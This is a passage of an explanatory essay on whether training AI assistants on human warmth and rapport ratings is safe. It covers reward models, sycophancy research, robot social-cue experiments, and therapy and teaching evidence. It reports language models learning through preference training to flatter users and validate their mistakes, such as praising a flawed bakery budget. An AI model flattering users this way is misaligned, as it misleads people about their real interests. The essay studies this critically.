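# Can human ratings of warmth and rapport safely be used to train AI assistants?

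## What is being rated, and how a rating becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text, and their developers train them partly on human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the better one, or press a thumbs-up button under an answer they liked. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answers people rated highly. Much of what people like in an answer is its manner. They like to feel that someone has listened to them and wishes them well. Whether developers can safely train on such ratings depends on how closely that feeling matches the help people actually get, and a single reply can produce one without the other.

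Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she will resign on Friday to open a bakery. Her budget shows a monthly profit of $2,000, but it omits the $3,000 monthly rent she mentions. A flattering answer would congratulate her, praise her careful budget and wish her well with the opening. A kind correction would say that she has obviously put a lot of work into the idea, point out the missing rent, and suggest that she keep her job until the budget balances. A curt correction would say only that the budget omits the rent and that she will lose $1,000 a month.

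### Warmth, competence, rapport and helpfulness

Social psychologists describe first impressions with the stereotype content model, which has two main dimensions, warmth and competence. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, trace these to two things a social animal must work out when it meets another: whether the other intends good or ill (warmth), and whether it can act on that intention (competence). *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, a study of how people judge AI systems, cites earlier evidence that people infer warmth from how closely the other's interests seem to match their own, and that trust in other people depends more on warmth than on competence.

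A chatbot's wording is most of the evidence users have that it shares their interests. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as "the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent". Because this definition depends on what users infer, a developer can make a model warmer by changing its phrasing, without making its answers any more useful to the user.

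Still, a reply can be both warm and right, as the kind correction shows. Lambert's textbook on preference training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a similar pair of replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one amounts to "you'll be fine, practise and get some sleep". The warmer one, which is arguably also more useful, acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember.

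Ratings of warmth and competence also overlap. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a language model's warmth and competence separately. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased perceived warmth by about 1.75 points, but raising competence from minimal to medium also increased it, by about 1.1 points. A further increase in competence had no detectable additional effect. Ratings of "cognitive empathy", roughly how well the model seemed to grasp the other person's point of view, rose about equally with either quality. So a developer who asks people whether they felt understood is partly measuring how capable the model seemed. The two ratings can still differ. In an experiment with 24 people and a small rolling robot, *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2021)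 found that people perceived one style of movement as warmer than another, although both seemed similarly competent. Seeming competent is also different from being correct. The baker overlooked the rent herself, so the flattering answer may seem perfectly competent to her.

Rapport is narrower than warmth because it needs two parties. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, argue that it exists only in interaction and has three components: mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and caring) and coordination (the sense of being in step). Positivity matters most in early encounters, while coordination matters more later on. They also note that a person can display attention and friendliness without feeling either, and the other person may still feel rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because it requires taking the other person's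 perspective. If this applies to chatbots, it is slightly worrying, because many ratings cover a single reply or a short exchange, where positivity matters most and is easier to fake than coordination.

Finally, helpfulness is how well an answer serves the user's real interests, whether or not she can tell at the time. Both corrections contain the fact the baker needs. The curt one might still be less helpful if it annoys her so much that she stops reading, so manner can affect helpfulness.

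### From predicting text to answering people

Building an assistant starts with pretraining, in which developers train a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

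The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on the same prediction task using example answers written by people or other models. The model learns the format of question and reply, and some of the tone. SFT pushes the model towards one particular text, token by token. Preference training, which follows, uses judgements that one whole answer is better than another. Lambert credits preference training with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that users have come to expect.

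In the best-known form of this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and people choose among them. Developers use records of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that developers usually include a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and that in production they repeat the process, updating the data and the reward models as they go.

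A reward signal is a score that training pushes upwards, and there is often more than one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes combining signals about whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, so a warmth rating, which is seldom the only target, could have little effect at a small weight and a considerable effect at a large one.

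A model can also pick up a habit of pleasing people before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested openly documented models at successive points in training and found the habit largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### How a reward model learns from choices

The standard reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

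P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which each item has a hidden strength p and judges choose A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the formula.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the flattering answer with the curt correction, and 73 choose the flattery. The formula reproduces that split when the flattering answer scores one point higher, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. The reward model is fitted by minimizing the sum of a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. With a one-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 for each vote for the flattering answer and 1.31 for each vote for the curt correction, and the total over the 100 votes is smallest when the gap is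 very close to one. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant receives one more point of reward for flattery than for a curt correction. This result depends a good deal on which pairs annotators see. If they had compared the flattering answer with the kind correction and preferred the correction, training would have pushed the assistant away from flattery.

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, so the score has no built-in level for "good enough" or "true". As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and both may be wrong. The data also leaves out the reason for each choice, so a vote for tone looks the same as a vote for accuracy. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Some early projects had annotators mark how much better one answer was on an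 eight-point scale, then reduced the marks to a win or loss. This gives a slight preference for a friendly opening the same weight as the discovery that someone is about to lose $1,000 a month. Meta built the size of the preference into the reward model for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### Four sources of the signal

Ratings traditionally come from paid annotators, who work from detailed instructions. Lambert puts the price of one comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. An annotator looking at the bakery question sees the answers side by side and can take the time to check the sums. She cannot see the baker's savings, how the baker would react to a curt reply, or whether the bakery survives. She also has to imagine herself as the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Preference Data to Personalization*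 that the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, whereas votes on the public site Chatbot Arena come from real users comparing models. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. He also passes on a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

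Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person with the problem. The baker knows her savings and her temperament far better than any annotator does. But she usually sees one answer with nothing to compare it to, she can press the button within seconds, and she is the one who missed the rent. Writing about a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI said both that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Both can be true because people are good at noticing when an answer ignores their question but much worse at noticing when it leaves their mistake uncorrected.

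Developers can collect engagement metrics without asking users for a rating. They record how long people stay and whether they close the tab, repeat a question or come back, then treat these figures as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. A long conversation about the bakery might mean that the baker is making progress or that she is going in circles, and the log looks the same either way. These metrics can affect a model even if they never enter the reward signal. OpenAI describes using patterns of use, along with thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, in A/B tests, where a small number of users try a candidate model before release. Developers use these tests to choose between finished models, but a company that keeps releasing whichever version people use more is still optimising for use, in larger and slower steps than it would through training.

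The cheapest rater is another language model, called an LLM judge, which grades answers for less than a cent each, usually against a written rubric. It can check the baker's arithmetic immediately, but it has only her message to go on and gets no information about what happens afterwards. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Averaging many ratings tends to reduce noise but not bias, because the same bias is present in every rating.

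Such a bias can come from the wording of the rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, using a prompt that did not mention flattery. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". A judge following it would rank the flattering answer above both corrections. The researchers deliberately picked values that looked likely to go wrong in this way, so the example shows that a kind-sounding criterion can reward agreement, but not how often developers write one.

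### Sycophancy, and what "safely" means

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something out of them. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) repeatedly mention insincerity and self-gain. Language model researchers apply the term to flattery regardless of motive, and their usage still varies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), for example, mentions one paper that switched to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts. The most useful definition for a discussion of ratings is agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant.

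The "beyond" matters because plenty of agreement is deserved. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test for sycophancy that requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift does damage, for instance by leaving out a correction the user needed. The flattering answer meets all three, but the kind correction does not, because a friendly tone by itself satisfies neither of the last two. The test has so far been piloted on only 48 items. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a similar idea, inappropriate agreement, and first ask whether the user's claim is valid. Their automated grader matched the majority view of three authors on 275 of 299 examples, so people who share a definition can apply it fairly consistently.

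Agreement with a false claim is easy to catch. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, anyone with the right answer can mark the error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which uses that example, treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour from agreement. Unwarranted approval of someone's conduct is harder to catch. If the baker adds that she has not told her husband, whose savings she is spending, and the assistant applauds her courage, the assistant has said nothing false. To call the reply sycophantic, someone has to judge what her conduct deserved, and reasonable people will sometimes differ. A test with an answer key will miss this kind of approval, so a model could learn to agree with fewer false claims while getting worse at telling people what they would rather not hear about themselves.

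Training on a rating counts as safe if it doesn't make the model's answers less accurate, users' judgement less sound or their wellbeing worse, compared with the same model trained without that rating. The developer must also be sure to notice if any of these harms does occur.

There are good reasons to insist on the second condition, which is easy to forget. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, four of them did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but all five made more mistakes on other questions. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, its tests and user trials looked mostly good, but none of its launch checks measured sycophancy. The bakery has the same problem on a small scale. The flattering answer gets a thumbs-up the same evening, but the first month's loss shows up much later in the baker's bank account, which no one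 training the model will see.

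## Robot experiments: which cues raise ratings of sociability

When an assistant tells the baker that she has obviously put a lot of work into her idea, the kind words are part of the answer, so it is hard to tell how much they raised her rating. This is easier to study with robots, because an experimenter can add a nod or change where a robot's head points while keeping its words and task the same. If the ratings change, the new cue is the likely reason. Most researchers who run these experiments want robots that people will tolerate in shops, corridors and clinics, but their results also show how much a cue can raise ratings by itself.

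### What the questionnaires measure

The Godspeed questionnaires, published in 2009, have five scales: anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. People mark a point between two opposite words, and the likeability pairs include unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind and awful/nice. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from 2017, people rate how well each of 18 words fits the robot. Six of them make up the warmth score: "happy", "feeling", "social", "organic", "compassionate" and "emotional". The rest cover competence, with words such as "capable" and "reliable", and discomfort, with words such as "strange" and "awkward". The Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale measures perceived sociability, or how socially able and pleasant people find a robot, with the words "warm", "trustworthy", "likeable" and "friendly". It measures disturbance separately,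 with "scary", "creepy", "uncanny" and "weird".

Scales with similar names can give different results. Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, used both RoSAS warmth and Godspeed likeability to study a robot that passed people in a narrow shop aisle. When the robot kept moving as it passed instead of stopping, people rated it as warmer but no more likeable. The researchers suggest that words such as "organic" measure whether a robot seems alive rather than friendly. So a warmth score can rise just because a machine seems livelier.

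None of these words describes what the robot did for anyone. A customer who left the shop with the wrong groceries could truthfully rate the robot as friendly, kind and pleasant. People also tend to fill in the questionnaire from memory, and often they have met only one version of the robot. Like a user who sees a single answer from an assistant, they then have nothing to compare it with.

### Gaze

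The clearest benefit of gaze comes from an experiment in which it helped people do a task. In *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot*, Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos (2021) analysed data from 276 people who made sandwiches on a screen by clicking on ingredients as Pepper, a humanoid robot, named them in a video. Pepper either faced the camera throughout or turned its head towards each ingredient. The head turns raised average ratings of warmth from 2.42 to 2.62 and of competence from 3.49 to 3.80, and cut the average time to click on an ingredient from about 2.6 seconds to 2.2.

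People over 64 were slower overall than younger adults, but the head turns sped up both groups by about the same amount. The older group's discomfort ratings were the same for both versions, while the younger group's fell slightly when Pepper moved its head. Of the 276 people, 116, spread over both age groups, said they had noticed no difference between the versions. They were no faster with the moving robot and rated it no higher. Because this group was self-selected, the comparison is only suggestive, but the better ratings and the practical help seemed to occur together.

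Gaze mattered less when a robot was just passing by. In *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction*, Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues (2013) had 72 students walk down a narrow hallway while a wheeled robot called Ava crossed their path. Ava's head pointed in the direction of travel, at the student, or first at the student and then at its destination. Ava also either slowed down to let the student pass or sped up and cut in front. The students then rated Ava's social presence, the sense of being in the company of another social being. The direction of the head made no detectable difference, but students rated Ava higher when it gave way (an average of 3.69 out of 5) than when it cut in (3.53).

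The gap was wider on items about how the robot perceived the student, such as "Ava found it easy to understand me". On these, the robot scored 3.64 when it gave way and 3.20 when it cut in. It was following programmed rules in both cases, so the students seem to have inferred understanding from polite driving. The result for gaze is less conclusive than it looks. Ava has a head but no face, which Fiore and colleagues acknowledge made the cue weak. Each student also saw only one style of gaze but both styles of driving, which makes differences in gaze harder to detect.

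Koller, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic gaze and human views*, tested the effect of a robot's gaze in conversation. The robot, Pepper, asked each of 96 people, mostly students, about a favourite film and then listened. It looked away for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group (a human listener looks away for roughly 30%). The groups did not differ significantly in how attentive or capable they found the robot, or in how comfortable they felt. But people said much less when Pepper looked away only 10% of the time, averaging 180 words, compared with 309 when it looked away half the time. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so gaze may still have had a small effect on the ratings.

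People rated Pepper's attention fairly high, with average scores from about 3.5 to 3.9 out of 5, even though its head followed a ten-second cycle unrelated to what anyone said. A hidden experimenter triggered its few lines, mainly after a three-second pause, and the robot processed nothing people said about the films. Those who talked for longer tended to rate it as less attentive. Koller and colleagues suggest that they missed the nods and murmurs of a human listener.

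*I Can See It in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 52 students looked during three sessions with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Each session had a ten-minute game, in which the student described countries for the robot to guess, with a two-minute chat before and after. During the chats the robot looked at the student more than 99% of the time, so the amount of eye contact depended almost entirely on how much the student looked at the robot.

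Students who looked at the robot more in the closing chat rated it as warmer, but their gaze explained only about 3% of the variation in warmth. Even this small effect may be overstated, because the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and the analysis treated 134 chats from 52 people as independent. During the game, looking at the robot more was associated with lower scores, probably because the shared screen was the more useful place to look. Nobody controlled where the students looked, so the study cannot show that looking at a robot makes people like it.

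### Voice

The best tone of voice seems to depend on the job. In *EmojiVoice*, Tuttösí, Mehta and colleagues (2025) played three synthetic voices to 24 people, who watched a robot first help someone with a broken coffee machine and then tell a fairy tale. All three voices read the same script for each task, but one was flat, one was steadily pleasant, and one changed emotion from phrase to phrase. For the helper, listeners rated the pleasant voice 7.0 out of 10 for suitability, the changeable voice 5.3 and the flat voice 4.5. For the story, the changeable voice scored highest, at 6.1, but its lead over the pleasant voice (5.3) was small enough to be due to chance.

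Listeners described the same flat voice as tired and depressed when it was helping, but as neutral when it was telling a story. Some found the changeable voice "a bit sassy" in the helper. In each task, three people preferred the flat voice because they thought a robot should sound robotic. The design is flawed because everyone heard the voices in the same order, and the winning voice came last in both tasks. It may have done better partly because listeners remembered it best or had warmed to the script by then.

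In a third test, eight people made up stories with a system in which a language model chose the emotion for each line. The system once said in a laughing voice that a princess had fallen deeper into addiction, which the listener found funny but inappropriate. An expressive voice can apparently make a worse impression when it clashes with the words.

A larger trial found no clear benefit from changing pitch. In *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 181 people to one of four versions of Nao, a small humanoid robot, playing a medical receptionist. One version raised its pitch by 15% for cheerful lines and lowered it by 15% for an apology. Another leaned forward while the patient spoke. A third made small confessions, such as "I'm a little nervous about this task", and a fourth did none of these.

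The robot's average score for perceived empathy was 44.2 when it leaned, 43.8 when it made confessions, 42.0 in the neutral version and 41.3 when its pitch changed. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance, and ratings of the robot's attention did not differ significantly either. People were more likely to call the version with changing pitch boring. In a quick check beforehand, one viewer in ten had confused it with the neutral version, so the change may have been too subtle.

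People's behaviour changed more than their ratings did. They spent 79% of the time looking at the leaning robot, compared with 69% for the neutral one, and 31 of 46 leaned towards it, compared with 8 of 43. Nearly half laughed with the confessing robot, mostly when it told them "I forget things too sometimes", while fewer than one in five did with the neutral robot. Johanson and colleagues point out that 148 of the 181 participants had never interacted with a robot before and met only one version. Excitement at meeting any robot may have pushed all the ratings up. The gap in empathy between leaning and neutral was about a third of a standard deviation, too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably, so a modest effect remains possible.

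### Movement and expression

The strongest result for movement comes from Senft and colleagues, who had 23 people collect groceries in a mock shop while a robot clerk came towards them along aisles 95 centimetres wide. The robot always moved aside, and in half the versions it also turned its body 60 degrees towards the person just before they met. Turning had a very large effect on ratings of warmth, accounting for about 60% of the variation not explained by the other factors in the analysis, and it also raised likeability. People called the turning robot kind and caring, though some felt it was monitoring them. All the participants were Japanese, and habits of passing and personal space differ between cultures.

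A nod can also raise ratings of sociability, at least from someone close enough to receive it. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people watch a robot pass a group of pedestrians in virtual reality. From the position of the nearest pedestrian, 0.95 metres from the robot's path, a nod towards the viewer raised sociability from 3.50 to 4.48 out of 7. From overhead, the score was 3.99 with or without the nod. The nod did not reduce ratings of how disturbing the robot seemed, which went from 2.51 to 2.91, a rise that could easily be chance.

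The nod may not account for all of the improvement, because the robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding. The researchers also did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons. For the pedestrian farthest from the robot, they report the improvement as significant in one part of the paper and not significant in another. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a small courtesy helps at close range, but weak evidence of how much it helps.

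A robot's expressions can make it seem warm even when people misread them. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people ten clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a movable head and antennae but no facial expressions. In each clip it acted out one emotion with movements and wordless sounds. Viewers named the intended emotion only 30.5% of the time, and love only 1% of the time. But they rated the robot's warmth at 5.20 out of 7 when it acted amused and 2.29 when it acted angry. The more positive an expression seemed, the warmer they found the robot. The viewers had never dealt with this robot, it had done nothing for them, and each clip lasted only about ten seconds.

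A robot's appearance can affect ratings even when its behaviour doesn't change much. Perugia and colleagues gave the Furhat robot one of three projected faces, while a trained operator kept its behaviour comparable. Students rated the humanlike face at 4.99 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 3.87 for a mechanical face and 3.44 for a blend of the two, and they also rated it as more competent. But students playing with the humanlike robot did not score significantly better in the game, and if anything those playing with the blend did best. The ratings need some caution, because a combined test of all six impressions found no significant effect of the face, and the differences appeared only when each impression was tested separately.

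### Are these cues superficial?

Some of these cues improve what a robot does as well as the impression it makes. Pepper's head turns showed people where to look. In ordinary conversation, gaze also helps people take turns. Speakers look away during a pause to show that they have not finished, or while they work out what to say next, and listeners look at the speaker far more than the speaker looks at them. Listeners also nod to show that they are following. A robot that does these things at the right moments is easier to talk to, which is a modest benefit.

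The robot's turn in the shop aisle comes closer to deserving the word. Two people in a narrow space turn their bodies to make room, but this robot was roughly round, so turning freed almost no space. The turn was an accurate signal that the robot had detected someone coming, since it turned only when its sensors had done so. However, the version that did not turn detected the customer just as well and moved aside in the same way. The turning robot was rated warmer because it displayed its attention more visibly, although it was no more attentive than the other version.

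A display also has to come at the right time. In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (2007), Gratch, Wang and colleagues tested the rapport agent, an animated listener that nodded and shifted its posture in response to a speaker's voice and movements. They compared it with a version whose feedback was not timed to the speaker. People felt more rapport with the well-timed listener, which did about as well as human listeners, so the number of nods alone does not explain the effect.

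The result also suggests that a listener can make people feel in step with it without taking their perspective. The rapport agent produced a good deal of that feeling by responding to cues such as changes in the speaker's pitch and head movements. It did not analyse the meaning of what people told it, so it could not have known whether a story was happy or sad. Feeling in step with a listener is therefore some evidence that it is reacting to you, but much weaker evidence that it has understood you.

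*What robots can teach us about intimacy* (Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2016) varied what a robot said as well as how it moved. Participants told a personal story to a small robot that did not look human, and it replied with gestures and text that were either responsive or unresponsive. Participants found the responsive robot more appealing, approached it more readily, and were more willing to have it as a companion at a stressful time. Because the words and gestures changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is still closer to using a chatbot than a nod in a corridor is, because part of the robot's response was text.

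### Users' reactions as a reward signal

Questionnaires interrupt people, so some researchers have looked for signals that a machine could read during a conversation. In *Sympathy Begins with a Smile, Intelligence Begins with a Word* (2017), Novikova, Dondrup and colleagues recorded people's faces, voices and words as they talked to a robot, then compared the recordings with the ratings people gave afterwards. Happy expressions on users' faces correlated strongly with liking the robot, and facial expressions and prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech) were the better predictors of likeability. Features of the dialogue, such as how many turns the person took, were more closely related to how intelligent the robot seemed. The researchers proposed using such signals as an online reward, so that a robot could adjust its behaviour through reinforcement learning during the conversation.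 Perugia and colleagues suggest something similar for automatic gaze tracking.

The researchers chose these signals because they predicted ratings, so at best the signals are a proxy for ratings, which are themselves a proxy for whether the robot helped. Smiles are attractive for training because they are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but a robot that learned to make users smile would have no more information about whether it had helped than the questionnaires provide.

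The signals can also conflict with each other. In the film conversations, people who talked for longer tended to rate Pepper as less attentive, so a robot rewarded for long conversations might learn different habits from one rewarded for seeming attentive. Looking at Furhat went with lower scores in the map game but with liking in the chats. A robot medical receptionist rewarded for laughter might learn to keep telling patients that it forgets things too, whether or not that was true. None of these experiments trained a robot on such a reward, so the correlations only suggest these risks.

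### From robots to text

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to a text assistant, which cannot turn its head or get in anyone's way, but some of the cues have written counterparts. The receptionist's confessions were only words, so a chatbot could make them just as easily. "That sounds exhausting" can convey some of the sympathy of a nod, and exclamation marks and emojis can convey some of the cheerfulness of a voice. The coffee machine and fairy tale results suggest that the same cheerfulness could suit one request and grate in another, which is a reason to be wary of a single warmth score averaged over many kinds of conversation.

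The proposed reward can be used for text assistants with little change. The developer can count users' thanks, jokes and further messages instead of smiles, which a text assistant cannot see.

Written cues can also be more informative than most of the robots' cues. Pepper could look at a speaker at timed intervals without processing what the speaker said, but an assistant must process what the baker wrote to restate her problem accurately. A restatement is therefore better evidence of understanding than eye contact, although even an assistant that restates her plan perfectly can fail to mention the rent.

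The biggest difference between these robots and a text assistant is that a robot can nod without changing what it says. Pepper named the same ingredients whether or not it moved its head. A text assistant has only its words, so training it to sound warmer changes the same words that carry its facts, corrections and advice. Experiments on nods and gaze can show that people give higher ratings to a pleasant manner, but not whether a model trained on those ratings would stay as accurate.

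## Do people who feel understood fare better?

Nods and kind phrases can raise a warmth rating, but the rating is still a usable proxy for help if the people who feel best understood also tend to end up best off. Checking this takes studies that measured both how people felt about whoever was helping them and a separate result, such as symptoms, exam scores or exercise. Researchers have run such studies on therapists and teachers for decades, and more recently on machines.

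### The working alliance in therapy

The best case for warmth comes from psychotherapy. Researchers study the working alliance, which the psychologist Edward Bordin divided into a bond between therapist and client, agreement on the goals of therapy, and agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them. They typically measure it by asking clients how much they agree with statements such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

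*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients. The correlation between the alliance and treatment outcome was 0.28, so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of clients with a below-average alliance. Alliance ratings are therefore informative across many clients, but they are a poor guide to how any one client is doing.

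Little of this correlation seems to come from some people giving high marks on every questionnaire. After statistical adjustment, the correlation was 0.25 when clients reported their own outcomes, 0.22 when independent observers reported them, and 0.23 for other sources such as days of sobriety or readmission to hospital. It was about as strong in 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, so it does not depend on the client and therapist being in the same room. It was weaker for people with substance use problems (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15).

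However, only one part of an alliance score, the bond, resembles a warmth rating. The other two parts concern the work of therapy. Flückiger and colleagues remind therapists that agreeing on goals does not mean automatically accepting the client's, and that a strong alliance often results from negotiation. In a session they reproduce, a client with an anxiety disorder calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist agrees that it is hard work and enjoys the joke, but then explores why the client is reluctant. The client might have rated the therapist higher that day if the therapist had simply told him to forget the diary.

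### Cause or consequence?

Researchers can't test whether a good relationship with a therapist causes improvement by randomly assigning some clients a bad one, because that would be unethical and a bad relationship is hard to define. The obvious alternative explanation is that clients grow fond of their therapist because they have started to feel better. *Early in-session predictors of response to trauma-focused cognitive therapy* cites a study of depression in which a strong alliance followed improvement instead of preceding it. It also cites a suggestion that the bond in particular may depend on earlier improvement. This is a problem for warmth ratings, which resemble the bond more than any other part of the alliance.

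In 66 of the studies that Flückiger and colleagues pooled, researchers reported the correlation both before and after adjusting for factors such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had already improved. The adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, a drop small enough to be due to chance, but it couldn't account for factors the researchers hadn't measured.

A better test follows the same people from session to session. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this using 17 datasets with 5,350 patients in their first seven sessions. When patients rated the alliance higher than usual for them, their symptoms tended to be lower than usual at the start of the next session. Patients who arrived with fewer symptoms than usual also tended to rate the alliance higher afterwards.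 The researchers describe an upward spiral in which each improves the other.

Because this method compares patients with themselves, it rules out explanations based on fixed traits, such as a cheerful temperament, but not those based on things that change from week to week, such as finding a new job. Alliance ratings and wellbeing also both tend to rise during treatment, so they can be correlated even if neither affects the other.

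Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder suggests how a good relationship might help. Treatment usually involves exposure, in which patients deliberately face what they fear. The review *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes three studies in which the benefit of the alliance came entirely through patients doing their exposure tasks. The most recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no effect of the alliance on symptoms.

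If the first group of studies is right, the relationship works by getting people to do something unpleasant. An assistant could help the baker the same way if its kindness persuaded her to go back to the budget she would rather not look at. The alliance probably contributes to recovery, but some of the 8% likely arises because recovery improves the rating.

### Felt learning and tested learning

Teaching is a harder test, because students often can't tell how much they have learned until they sit an exam. The most useful studies compare sections of a large course that have different teachers but a common exam, to see whether the sections that liked their teachers more also scored higher. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen put the correlation at 0.43, and universities have long used results like this to justify judging teachers by student ratings.

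Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed this evidence and found that the high figure came from small studies. Studies with few sections reported large correlations, while those with many sections found little or none. We would expect this pattern if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. When the researchers combined all the available studies and adjusted for this bias, they found no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

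A rating with no link to learning would be useless for choosing teachers but would do little damage. A rating that favours less effective teaching would do more, and an experiment in Harvard physics classes found this pattern. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly split students between two ways of teaching the same material. One group listened to a polished lecture, while the other worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for a second topic, so every student experienced both methods.

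Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class, but felt that they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers think that students mistook the effort of the active class for poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture for good learning. Because the students were assigned at random, the teaching method caused both results. Anyone who chose between the two methods based on the students' impressions would have picked the one that taught them less.

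This was a small experiment in one subject, and students rated their own learning, not their teacher's warmth. But people could easily make the same mistake with an assistant. A correction that makes the baker redo her sums takes her more effort than an answer that leaves her plan alone.

### An exercise adviser that people liked

Experiments can be cleaner with machines than with therapists, because researchers can randomly assign people to a friendlier version of a machine but not of a therapist. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard had 101 people use an exercise programme daily for a month. Some were advised by Laura, an animated character who made small talk, expressed sympathy, joked and referred back to earlier conversations. Others got equivalent advice from a version of Laura without this social behaviour.

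People who used the sociable version of Laura liked, respected and trusted her more, even after four weeks, and were more eager to keep working with her. Bickmore and Picard measured the relationship with a questionnaire from research on the working alliance, so the comparison with therapy is fairly direct. But they found no detectable difference in how much the two groups exercised.

A month may have been too short. If the sociable Laura's users had stuck with the programme for a year while the others gave up, they might well have exercised more in the end. Only a few dozen people used each version, so the study could also have missed a modest effect. Still, a developer who had trained Laura on ratings, or on people's wish to come back, would have received a strong signal in favour of the social behaviour and no evidence that it made people exercise more.

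### Robots run by language models

Recent experiments have used language models to generate what a robot says, which makes the robots more like the assistants people use now. The most informative experiment is *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025), in which 63 people played a drawing game with a humanoid robot called NICO. In each of 12 rounds, a person had 30 seconds to sketch an object, and the pair earned a point if the robot guessed it. The language model played an agreeable art teacher for some people and a rude, snarky one for others.

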